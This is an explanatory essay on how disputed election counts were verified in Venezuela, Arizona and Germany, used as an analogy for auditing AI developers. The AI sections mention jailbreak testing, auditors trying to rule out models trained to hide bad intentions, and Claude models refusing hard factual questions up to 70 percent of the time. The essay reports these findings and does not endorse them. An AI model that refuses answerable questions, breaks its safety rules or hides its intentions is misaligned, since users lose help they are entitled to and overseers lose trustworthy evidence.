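The authorities had disqualified the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, so her coalition nominated a retired diplomat, Edmundo González. The coalition expected the electoral council to announce a false result and spent months preparing to prove it was false. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes how the coalition trained 90,000 party representatives to stay in the polling stations until they had a copy of the tally sheet. They scanned the QR codes on the sheets with a custom-made app, which gave the campaign the numbers at once. Other volunteers carried the sheets to scanners by car, motorcycle and boat.

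Officials kept some witnesses out of polling stations and refused to give others copies of the tally sheets. By August 1, the opposition had still published sheets online from 81.7 percent of polling stations. Voters could enter their identity number on the website and see the sheet from the machine they had used.

| Count | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, July 29 | 4,445,978 (44%) | 5,150,092 (51%) |
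| Electoral council, August 2 | 5,326,104 (43%) | 6,408,844 (52%) |
| Opposition's sheets | 7,156,462 (67%) | 3,241,461 (30%) |
| Opposition's sheets, plus a Maduro vote from every registered voter at the missing stations | 7,156,462 (50%) | 6,818,005 (48%) |

The last row is the Carter Center's worst case. The stations with no published sheet had 3,576,544 registered voters. If all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by about 338,000 votes. Maduro probably had more support at these stations than at the rest, but the calculation does not assume they were typical.

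### What the council did not publish

Venezuelan law requires the council to publish results for each machine, but it announced only national totals, citing a cyberattack on its website. The Carter Center points out that the council could have given the parties the detailed results on a flash drive. The council also canceled three post-election audits. One would have examined the transmission system, and another would have compared a random sample of machines with their sheets and paper receipts.

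The first official totals look as if somebody calculated them from percentages. They add up to 10,058,774 votes. Maduro's total equals 51.2 percent of that number and González's equals 44.2 percent, each rounded to the nearest whole vote. If the counts were real, the chance of both matches would be about one in 100 million. An official might have calculated the totals from rounded percentages, but then the announced totals were not counts. Experts consulted by CNN called the official figures statistically improbable, as Amaya, Jiménez and Razo reported in *After Venezuela’s contested presidential vote*.

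The council had also called Maduro's lead of 704,114 votes irreversible. By its own later figures, about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted at that point.

### How outsiders checked the sheets

The Associated Press decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 sheets and found 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro, according to PBS. The Hill's *Venezuela's opposition trounced Maduro, election receipts show* reports that a Washington Post review produced nearly the same totals. Such checks show that the opposition's spreadsheet matched a set of sheets, as Kronick notes, but not that machines printed those sheets at the polling stations on election night.

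Other checks addressed that question. The Carter Center examined some original sheets as well as images and found all the required security features. The photographs varied in quality, as expected if thousands of people took them with their own phones. The Center also compared the published figures with the photographs for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. Checking the codes against the votes stored in the machines would have been a stronger test than finding them on the sheets, but the council had the machines.

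A Venezuelan fact-checking group compared the sheets with videos and photographs from election night. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports many matches and some small differences, often due to human error.

The United Nations sent four experts at the council's invitation. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) says that every sheet in a small sample had all the security features, which together "appear to be very difficult to be fabricated." The panel did not review the vote totals, so its report supports the sheets' authenticity but does not confirm González's margin.

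Kronick's best argument is that if the opposition had forged its tally sheets or rigged the machines, thousands of government supporters and officials would have had documents to prove it. Witnesses for Maduro's side also had a right to copies of the sheets, and the council had the forms from the hand counts. Yet in late August 2024, Kronick knew of no credible rival sheet. The Carter Center's final report, published in 2025, found that neither the council nor Maduro's party had produced any evidence for their claims. One of the center's experts told the Organization of American States that the ruling party and others "know the truth," according to CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election*.

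### The government's reply

The government called the sheets forgeries. National Assembly president Jorge Rodríguez argued that the opposition had bought the website's address the day before the vote and so had never meant to accept the result. Caracas Chronicles' *Debunking Chavista Allegations Against the Opposition’s Proof of Electoral Victory* (2024) rejects that inference. People who feared a false count would also have needed a website ready. Foreign minister Yván Gil dismissed the UN panel's report as "a series of lies," according to VOA.

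Maduro asked the country's highest court to review the result, and on August 22 it confirmed his victory. The court accepted the council's documents in private, with no opposition or independent observers present, and published neither the documents nor its method. Kenya's judges, by contrast, had counted an election commission's secrecy against it.

Proof of the count did not change who held power. The UN panel noted reports of more than 20 deaths and 1,000 arrests in the first days of protest. González fled to Spain in September, Machado went into hiding, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Maduro lost power only in January 2026, when American forces captured him, and his vice president took over instead of González. Many foreign governments had found the sheets convincing, but the opposition could not use them to make the courts or the army act.

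The opposition's tally sheets may still matter as a record. In December 2024, the UN Human Rights Committee ordered Venezuela to preserve its own tally sheets and other election materials, according to JURIST's *UN Human Rights Council orders Venezuela to preserve electoral materials amid investigation* (2024).

### Estimating the result from a sample

A group that cannot collect tens of thousands of sheets can use a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count. Observers go to a random sample of polling stations, watch the voting and the count, and report each station's result. Statisticians then project the national result. Because a quick count uses the votes themselves, it avoids the risk in an exit poll that people lie about how they voted.

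The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organization that supports election observers, gives a formula for the margin of error in NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*:

ME = (s / √n) × z

Here n is the number of voters in the sample, and s is the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in an even race between two candidates. The value of z is 1.96 if the observers want 95 percent confidence and 2.58 if they want 99 percent.

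The sample for Peru's 2001 presidential election was designed to cover 163,185 voters, which gives a margin of error of about 0.32 percentage points (0.5 / √163,185 × 2.58 ≈ 0.0032). Stations had about 160 voters each, so observers needed results from 1,020 stations.

This margin is too small, because people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike. A sample of 160 neighbors contains less information than 160 voters from across the country. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) therefore says the calculation must treat each station as a cluster. Counting each of Peru's 1,020 stations as a single observation would give a margin of about 4 points. NDI says the true margin lies between the two.

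Venezuela also had a quick count in 2024. *Estimating Vote Counts with Limited Electoral Integrity* (Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues, 2024) describes the method; one contributor used a pseudonym for safety. The project, AltaVista, sorted polling stations into seven groups by past support for the government and drew a sample of 1,500. It obtained verified results from 997 of them and estimated 66.1 percent for González and 31.4 percent for Maduro, each with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. A simpler formula would have given a margin of about 0.15 points because it ignores the differences between stations.

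Neither margin accounts for the missing third of the sample. If Maduro had won every vote at those stations, with similar turnout, he would have had about 54 percent in the full sample. AltaVista therefore had to assume that the missing stations resembled others in their group, which was not necessary with the full collection of sheets.

AltaVista was also not fully independent of the opposition. Kurmanaev and Singer (2024) reported in *Election results presented by Venezuela's opposition suggest Maduro lost decisively* that AltaVista's researchers were aligned with the opposition and used tally sheets collected by opposition witnesses. The reporters' own analysis came within 2 points of AltaVista's estimate and found that the same polling stations would have predicted three earlier elections to within 2 points. That is accurate enough to settle a 30-point dispute, but not a close race.

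The first major parallel count was in the Philippines in February 1986, when President Ferdinand Marcos ran against Corazon Aquino, although it aimed to collect results from the whole country instead of a random sample. A citizens' group called NAMFREL gathered tallies signed by election officials and hid them for safety, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippines*. The election commission's unofficial results, received by telephone, had Marcos ahead by 5.84 million votes to 5.39 million, while NAMFREL's count had Aquino ahead by 4.97 million to 4.18 million, according to *Who knows who leads?*, a report in The Press on February 11, 1986.

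Officials obstructed NAMFREL's work, according to NDI, and NAMFREL's count was incomplete. Marcos nevertheless fled two weeks later, after part of the army revolted and huge crowds protected the rebels. The rival count had given people a reason to reject the official result, but Venezuela's much stronger evidence did not lead to a comparable revolt. NDI says it has supported more than 170 parallel counts since Chile's 1988 plebiscite.

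### Who could hold copies for an AI model

If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and test it. With a closed model, customers have records of their own conversations and outsiders can test the public version, but the developer keeps the weights and the results of its internal tests. Embedded evaluators may see those results, though usually on the developer's terms.

A closer equivalent of the tally sheet would be a signed record of each safety test, sent to outsiders as soon as the test ends. The developer could encrypt the record, give copies to a competitor and a regulator, and hand over the key if a dispute arose. It would have to do this for every test, because otherwise it could send only favorable results. No leading developer appears to have such an arrangement.

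### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could complete the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks, more readily than its own models did. But it judged o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break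 its safety rules. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The findings that favored a competitor are the most convincing. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, and OpenAI gained little by reporting its own models' mistakes. Criticism of a competitor deserves more caution, especially since each company wrote its own tests and knew its own models better.

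The exercise covered only models that were already public. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings came out, so the results did not cover its newest model. The exercise produced useful new evidence about how the models behaved, but neither company received the other's internal test records, so neither could tell whether the other had described its earlier tests honestly.

Access also depended on consent. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. By contrast, Venezuelan law gives party witnesses a right to the tally sheet, although officials sometimes ignore it.

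### Competitors with a shared interest

González and Maduro could not both win, so each side had a strong reason to expose a false tally sheet. AI companies compete for customers and staff, but they can all prosper at once, and a scandal at one may bring regulation or public distrust on the rest. A company that publishes a damaging finding about a competitor can also expect that competitor to examine the company's own models more closely. Two companies could therefore be lenient with each other without agreeing to be.

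This weakens the argument from silence that Kronick could make in Venezuela. If OpenAI reports no serious problem with a Claude model, a skeptic cannot tell whether it found none or kept quiet to avoid a dispute. Competitors would be more credible if they committed in advance to publishing every result. A group that wants stricter limits on AI, and gains nothing from public confidence in the industry, could also choose some of the tests.

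### Employees as witnesses

Employees can see evidence that no competitor can, including failed tests and warnings that managers ignored. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, called for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

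California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law gives less protection to people in other jobs and to anyone who takes documents to a newspaper.

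A whistleblower's evidence is also easier to dispute than a Venezuelan tally sheet. The opposition had thousands of sheets from people who mostly did not know one another, while a company may face one former employee with a few documents. The company can call the documents incomplete or say the employee misunderstood them. If it had published a hash of each internal test report when staff finished it, outsiders could at least check that a leaked report was genuine without trusting either side.

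## Arizona's 2021 ballot review and the choice of AI auditors

After the 2020 US presidential election, Republicans in Arizona's Senate demanded and obtained all 2.1 million ballots cast in Maricopa County, which Joe Biden had won by about 45,000 votes. They gave the ballots to a company whose owner had already endorsed the idea that the election was rigged. With AI developers, people usually worry about the reverse, that a company will choose and pay an auditor who finds in its favor.

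### Who ran the review

In December 2020 the Arizona Senate subpoenaed ballots, voting machines, logs, usernames and passwords from Maricopa County, where more than half of the state's people live. *De-Weaponizing and Standardizing the Post-Election Audit* (Adler, 2022), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes what followed.

The Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a firm that had never audited an election. Some of its subcontractors appeared to have no election experience either. The firm's owner, Doug Logan, had supported claims on social media that the vote was rigged against Donald Trump. He was also one of the consultants who got into the voting system in Coffee County, Georgia, in January 2021.

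The Senate agreed to pay Cyber Ninjas $150,000, but Trump's supporters raised $5.7 million for the review, and Adler found it unclear where that money went. The state Republican Party also used the review in its fundraising messages.

The county had meanwhile hired two federally accredited laboratories to check its machines for signs of hacking or faults, and neither found a major concern. A doubter could fairly object that the county picked both laboratories and that they examined the equipment rather than the ballots. Their accreditation also covered only testing voting systems before sale, not auditing elections.

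Cyber Ninjas kept its procedures secret until a judge ordered their release. It made volunteer observers sign nondisclosure agreements, which election missions should refuse under the 2005 Declaration of Principles. Doug Logan, the company's chief executive, planned ways to keep reporters out or make their work difficult, while the organizers gave access to One America News Network and other friendly outlets.

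The review had no clear question to answer. Workers recounted the ballots, but they also looked for bamboo fibers, on a theory that somebody had shipped in ballots from Asia. Some rules changed after the work began. On the first day the counters had blue pens, and ballot scanners can read blue ink as a vote. The organizers replaced the pens after a reporter pointed this out. Jennifer Morrell, an expert on election audits, watched counters struggle to record the votes in two races as ballots sped past them on spinning wheels. She thought the method would produce many errors and saw nothing that would catch them.

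### What the hand count found

Cyber Ninjas' final report, in September 2021, gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer. Such close agreement is odd for a method as error-prone as the one Morrell described, so the firm's count adds little to what the official records already showed, even though the firm had every reason to want a different result.

The rest of the report was less favorable to the county. Adler quotes the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, which said the report's headings seemed "engineered for superspreaders of disinformation to use out of context." One claim was that 23,344 people had voted by mail from an old address. County officials replied that this can be legal, for example when voters are serving in the military or move shortly before an election. Another claim concerned people in different counties who shared a name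 and birth year, which is bound to happen among millions of voters. In January 2022, after checking each claim, the county reported fewer than 100 questionable ballots out of 2.1 million.

The review also damaged the equipment's chain of custody. Arizona's secretary of state, Katie Hobbs, warned that nobody could give adequate assurance that the machines were still safe to use. The county spent $3.2 million replacing them, and the review cost taxpayers nearly $5 million in total.

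### What separates an audit from a one-sided review

Adler compiled advice on audits from the Brennan Center, Verified Voting, the secretaries of state, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the US Government Accountability Office. These sources agree, among other things, that auditors should set their methods in writing in advance. A reviewer who can invent tests after seeing the data will nearly always find something suspicious. If 100 independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99 percent.

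Officials in Michigan and New Hampshire also investigated odd results from 2020, but they asked only what had caused the anomaly, which was a narrow enough question for the investigators to finish. In both states, the investigators found a mixture of human error and poor procedures.

Auditors also need experience with elections, because ordinary practice can look suspicious to people who have never run one. In Fulton County, Pennsylvania, a company with no apparent election experience spent an afternoon counting about 1,000 absentee ballots and copying data from voting machines. A nonprofit founded by Sidney Powell, one of Trump's lawyers, had arranged the contract. The company concluded that the county had mostly run the election well, but it also listed supposed problems with the machines, and Trump's allies circulated the report as evidence that the machines couldn't be trusted.

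Both parties should be able to watch, and the public should get the procedures and results. Publishing them lets people find mistakes the auditors missed, as Stark did with Georgia's batch sheets. Verified Voting adds that audits should happen routinely under the law, whatever the result. A party that orders a review only when it loses will never examine a wrong result in its own favor.

These recommendations conflict on one point. Several of the groups want election officials to keep control of the ballots and take part in the audit, because they know the procedures and can protect the evidence. But the Government Accountability Office warns of a "self-review threat" when auditors assess work they were involved in. Officials can keep custody without judging their own work if they open the boxes in front of both parties and someone else counts the ballots.

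### Standards for election auditors

According to Adler, Cyber Ninjas got the job because most states do not stop a legislature or official from hiring an unqualified firm. There is no national auditing standard and no credential for election auditors, so a voter cannot easily tell a serious auditor from a partisan one.

Adler suggests federal standards that states could choose to adopt, as most already do with the guidelines for voting machines. A private body could write them instead, as accountants do for their own profession. Adler also suggests a credential that states could require of any outsider who handles election equipment. A legislature could still ignore the rules unless the law made them binding, but reporters could at least judge a review against them.

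States could also give election audits to the offices that already audit government programs. Arizona's auditor general told senators in 2022 that the office had no expertise in elections and would have to train its staff. In 24 states the auditor is a partisan elected official, who might see a disputed election as a chance for publicity.

Two states already control who audits their elections. New Jersey's attorney general appoints an audit team that must include one expert in statistics and another in auditing. In New Mexico, the secretary of state hires an auditor whom the state auditor has approved. These officials may be partisan too, but the law at least sets qualifications for the auditors they choose.

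### What each AI assurance level takes on trust

AI developers rarely have to worry about having an auditor like Cyber Ninjas imposed on them, because nobody can examine their internal records without their permission or a legal order. They can choose an evaluator who knows the subject, follows a written method and asks few difficult questions. The resulting report might look more professional than Arizona's, but the public might still learn little from it.

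*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by AVERI, the nonprofit from the Gemini pilot, offers four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing audits. The levels describe how much an auditor has to assume.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; findings mainly concern one system | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
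| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states; the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still less, but the auditor cannot fully exclude serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out any deception that would matter to the findings | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says it has not trained its model to hide bad intentions. With the least access, an auditor might test the model and otherwise accept the company's answer. With more access, the auditor could read training records and question staff separately. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the records were complete, and there is no outside count of a company's training runs to check them against.

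Even at AAL-4, only the auditor would no longer have to trust the developer. The public would still have to rely on the auditor, because the paper allows companies to publish only a summary or redacted version of the report while showing the full one to their boards and sometimes to regulators. A skeptic therefore has reason to ask who chose the auditor as well as which level the audit reached.

The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between audit jobs and the industry. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

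Some of the people behind these proposals would benefit from them, because more mandatory audits would mean more work for their organizations. AVERI tests AI models itself, and the paper was co-written by staff of METR, Apollo Research, and UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification. Their interest does not make the levels wrong, and the paper openly admits that nobody can yet deliver the top two.

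### Illinois, Connecticut and the White House accord

By December 2026, two states and the White House had adopted different arrangements for outside checks on AI developers. In all three, the developer generally chooses and pays the auditor.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut's pilot | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Large frontier developers | Volunteers | Six companies, by voluntary pledge |
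| Who appoints the auditor | The developer | The developer, from a state-approved list | The company |
| Who pays | The developer | Normally the developer | The company |
| Who decides that the auditor is qualified | The law requires competence in frontier AI safety | The state's consumer-protection department | The company |
| What the public gets | Audit results, under rules in the law | A certification | Nothing guaranteed |

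Illinois's law is the only one of these that requires audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It covers frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency enforce it, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

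The first audits are due after January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must check each year whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and has adequate internal controls for meeting them. Such an audit supports claims about procedure better than claims about what a model can do. A developer with a weak published safety plan could pass by following it exactly.

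Illinois auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which barely exist for AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the only generally recognized framework for AI risk is a voluntary federal one from 2023. The group, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois bill, adds that the law has rules on access to audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish.

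Connecticut's pilot, which became law in spring 2026, is voluntary. The state sets safety outcomes, and its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations, private bodies that certify whether a product meets those outcomes. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. A company that fails could presumably carry on without a certificate, so customers could not tell whether a company without one had failed or had never applied.

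The White House accord covers the most powerful companies but has the fewest rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on September 29. Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and send all the resulting reports to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the two-page accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

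Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and if a board reads a report and then reassures the public, that reassurance still comes from the company.

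On December 3 the White House announced that the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors would therefore start before the companies had settled those standards, which the companies would write themselves. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies only "will aim" to meet the commitments and face no clear penalty if they fail.

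In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules. Without these definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm could even review controls it had helped design, which would again create a self-review threat.

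*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another working auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. This is a commercial argument, but the same pressure may make a voluntary market worse over time, because thorough work costs more and a company that only needs to show it has hired an auditor has little reason to pay for it.

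### The case for competing private verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers want to keep private auditors but have the government set the goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets." Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance," which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, turned Ball's version into draft legislation.

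Proponents of licensing several organizations to test frontier models note that legislators and agencies know less about the models than developers do, and that a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Under their proposal, the government would define an acceptable outcome and the licensed organizations would test for it. The organizations could change their methods as models change, and would compete to find better ones.

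Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers must examine the models themselves, not just confirm that developers followed their own procedures. Fathom also wants three separate parties to build the model, test it and decide what counts as safe. It criticizes OpenAI's proposal because developers would hire their own auditors and the federal government would set only the audit method, not the required outcome.

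Licensing would at least keep out an AI equivalent of Cyber Ninjas. It would also let the government revoke the license of a verifier that approved unsafe models. Transparency Coalition makes a similar argument about reputation, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. Andersen's collapse may have made later auditors more careful, but it came too late for Enron's investors. An AI verifier's collapse would also come too late for people harmed by a dangerous model it had approved.

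Fathom itself would limit competition. It argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and acknowledges that a competitive market is a more natural fit for voluntary checks of lesser harms. This concession is significant because catastrophic risks are what most worry skeptics of frontier developers.

### The case against letting developers choose

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, accepts much of the argument about expertise but objects to developers paying their verifiers. Verifiers compete for developers' business, so one that refuses a certificate may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and competition could lower standards instead of raising them. Licensing verifiers limits this only if the licensing agency can recognize a lenient test, but the case for private verifiers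 begins with the claim that agencies lack that expertise.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, could make the problem national. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. That is better than reporting only to a board, but under this kind of scheme the developer would still typically choose and pay the verifier.

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money paying for the harm. If it exaggerates the risk, it loses business to competitors with lower prices. The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but the insurer has its own capital at stake, unlike an ordinary auditor.

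Insurance should work best for harms that are fairly common and that a court can trace to one company. An insurer has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. It also cannot lose more than it owns, so if a disaster would bankrupt it whether the damage cost ten billion dollars or a trillion, the premium will not reflect the difference. Insurers may also keep their assessments private, in which case the public would learn that an insurer was willing to cover the developer, and perhaps at what price, but not why.

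Badly designed checks can also fail because they cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that such checks may do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to commission audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did, and changing who paid for the audits would not have fixed that.

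### Letting someone else assign the auditor

A regulator could assign the auditor, much as New Jersey's attorney general appoints the state's election audit team. The regulator would pay auditors from a common fund financed by developers' fees. An auditor could then report bad news without losing the fee or the next job. Anthropic has proposed part of this. Its June 2026 policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, according to Fathom. Anthropic still chose METR itself for its own embedded reviews, though METR takes no payment from it.

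Arizona's review shows the risk of letting a public body choose the auditor, because a public body chose Cyber Ninjas. A government could likewise choose an auditor to punish an AI company or to protect one. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing a list of qualified auditors before any dispute arose and drawing one by lot for each audit. The developer and a group of its critics might each strike a name from the list before the draw. Because neither side could choose the auditor, both would find it harder to dismiss the result.

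A draw needs enough qualified auditors, though. Few organizations can test a frontier model, and some, like METR, have social ties to the companies. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers would leave three after each side struck one, and fewer if any of those three had a conflict of interest. The regulator would probably have to let auditors borrow specialists from one another, which *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends. It would probably also have to publish the name and past employers of everyone who worked on the audit.

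## Germany's 2009 ruling that citizens must be able to check the count

Drawing an auditor by lot can make the choice fairer, but the public still has to take the auditor's word for what the evidence shows. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens themselves must be able to reliably check the essential steps of voting and counting in elections, without specialist knowledge.

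### The voting computers of 2005

In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five German states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys on a panel, and the machine stored the vote on an electronic module. When the polls closed, the machine counted the stored votes and printed the totals, but it did not print individual votes for voters to check. Voters generally liked the machines and found them easy to use, according to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*.

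EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports that the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged the use of Nedap voting machines. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment (2009), the two men argued that much of the election took place inside the machines, where nobody could watch it. A government laboratory had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Each machine could display a checksum, a code meant to show that its software matched the tested version. But the software calculated that code itself, so a manipulated program could display the expected one.

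The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court about tests on a similar Dutch voting machine. The tests showed that a person with modest technical knowledge and brief training needed under five minutes to swap the chip that held the software.

The ministry replied that people can tamper with paper elections too. It argued that laboratory tests, secure storage and local checks together made fraud very unlikely. Observers could also compare the number of votes with the number of voters. Parliament rejected the objections in December 2006, and the complainants went to the court.

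### What the court required

The judgment of March 3, 2009 rests on the principle that elections must be public, which the court derived from the constitution's provisions on democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Voters hand over state power in an election, so they need to be able to see that the transfer was lawful. Public checks expose manipulation and let officials refute unjustified suspicion. "Each citizen must be able to comprehend and verify the central steps," the judges wrote.

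The court thought voting computers made checks by citizens more necessary because one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it. Changing many paper ballots takes much more effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

Voters therefore need a way to confirm, without computer knowledge, that the machine recorded their vote correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. A message on a screen does not confirm this. Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters does not either, because a machine can record the right number of votes for the wrong parties. Officials could read the Nedap modules again, but that recount would use the same electronic record that no voter had been able to check.

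The court did allow machines that print each vote for the voter to inspect and keep the paper for a recount, as well as scanners that read hand-marked ballots. It also accepted some exceptions to the principle, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part. But it found no comparable reason to excuse the computers. Speed was not enough, since the constitution does not require a fast result and German officials usually have a provisional one within hours anyway.

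### Why certification did not satisfy the court

Stark and Wagner criticize the certification of voting machines because it gives only indirect evidence about who won. The German court's objection would apply even if the testing laboratory never made a mistake, because citizens' trust has to come from being able to verify the election themselves, and an official body cannot do that for them by testing sample machines. Seals, secure storage and criminal penalties do not solve the problem, because citizens still cannot see how the machine handled the votes.

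The complainants had asked for the test reports and the source code. The court held that publishing them would do little to help citizens check the count, because only specialists could evaluate them and they concern a stage long before anyone votes. The judges therefore did not decide whether the ministry had been right to keep them secret.

### Why the election stood

The court did not order a new vote. It saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and judged that any effect on the makeup of parliament was marginal at most. It decided that keeping an elected parliament in place mattered more than that possible effect. The judges also took into account that the violation was not deliberate, because the law had been unclear at the time.

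One of the complainants had pointed out a weakness in this reasoning. If a machine keeps no independent record, manipulation may leave no sign, so finding no sign of it is poor evidence that it didn't happen. The court was deciding whether the doubt justified removing members of parliament, not whether the count was right. Kenya's judges annulled an unverifiable result eight years later, but the election commission there had failed to obey a court order to open its records.

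The Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* stresses that the judgment does not ban voting computers in principle. In practice, the judgment ended their use in Germany, and NDI reports no further moves to adopt machines that comply with it.

### End-to-end verifiable voting

Cryptographers have developed a way to check an electronic count without trusting the machines or the officials. In end-to-end verifiable voting, each voter gets a coded receipt, and anyone can check a mathematical proof of the total. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, explain the idea for readers without a technical background. Systems differ, but a typical one works like this:

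1. The voter makes a choice. The machine encrypts it and commits to the result, usually by printing a code. The code does not reveal the choice.
2. The voter either casts this vote or challenges the machine. If challenged, the machine has to reveal what it encrypted. That ballot no longer counts, and the voter starts again.
3. Officials publish all the encrypted votes that people cast. Voters use their receipts to check that theirs are on the list.
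4. Officials calculate the total without revealing how any individual voted, and publish a proof that the total matches the list.

The challenge works because the machine cannot predict which voters will use it. If a machine attempts to alter 100 votes and each voter has a 5 percent chance of challenging it, the chance that all 100 alterations go undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

Bernhard and colleagues point out that a verifiable election is not verified until enough voters check it and officials act on what they find. Voters also need evidence that others will accept, because if receipts are easy to forge, someone could falsely claim that a vote is missing.

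Voters cannot do most of the mathematics by hand, so they need software. Anyone may write it, including a political party or a newspaper, and voters can use whichever program they trust. Benaloh and colleagues add that a program that reports that the total is wrong should identify an error specific enough for people to verify by hand.

### Does a proof for specialists meet the German standard?

Soon after the ruling, Buchmann and Volkamer, in *Verifiability in Electronic Voting*, hoped Germany would return to electronic voting within four years. They asked whether voters need only a checking tool they can use without specialist knowledge, or must also understand how it works. Demirel, Henning and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility Analysis of Prêt à Voter for German Federal Elections*, tested a well-known end-to-end system against German law and could not settle that question either. They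 concluded that no such system could pass if voters had to follow every mathematical step.

The court expressly left open whether other technical methods might comply, although Gat (2026) argues in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* that the ruling effectively disqualifies systems that rely on complex cryptography. The court's two reasons for dismissing published source code offer some guidance. A proof of the count overcomes one, because it concerns the votes people actually cast, but not the other, because only specialists can evaluate it. Letting voters choose their own software to check the proof helps, but they still have to rely on a program they cannot inspect.

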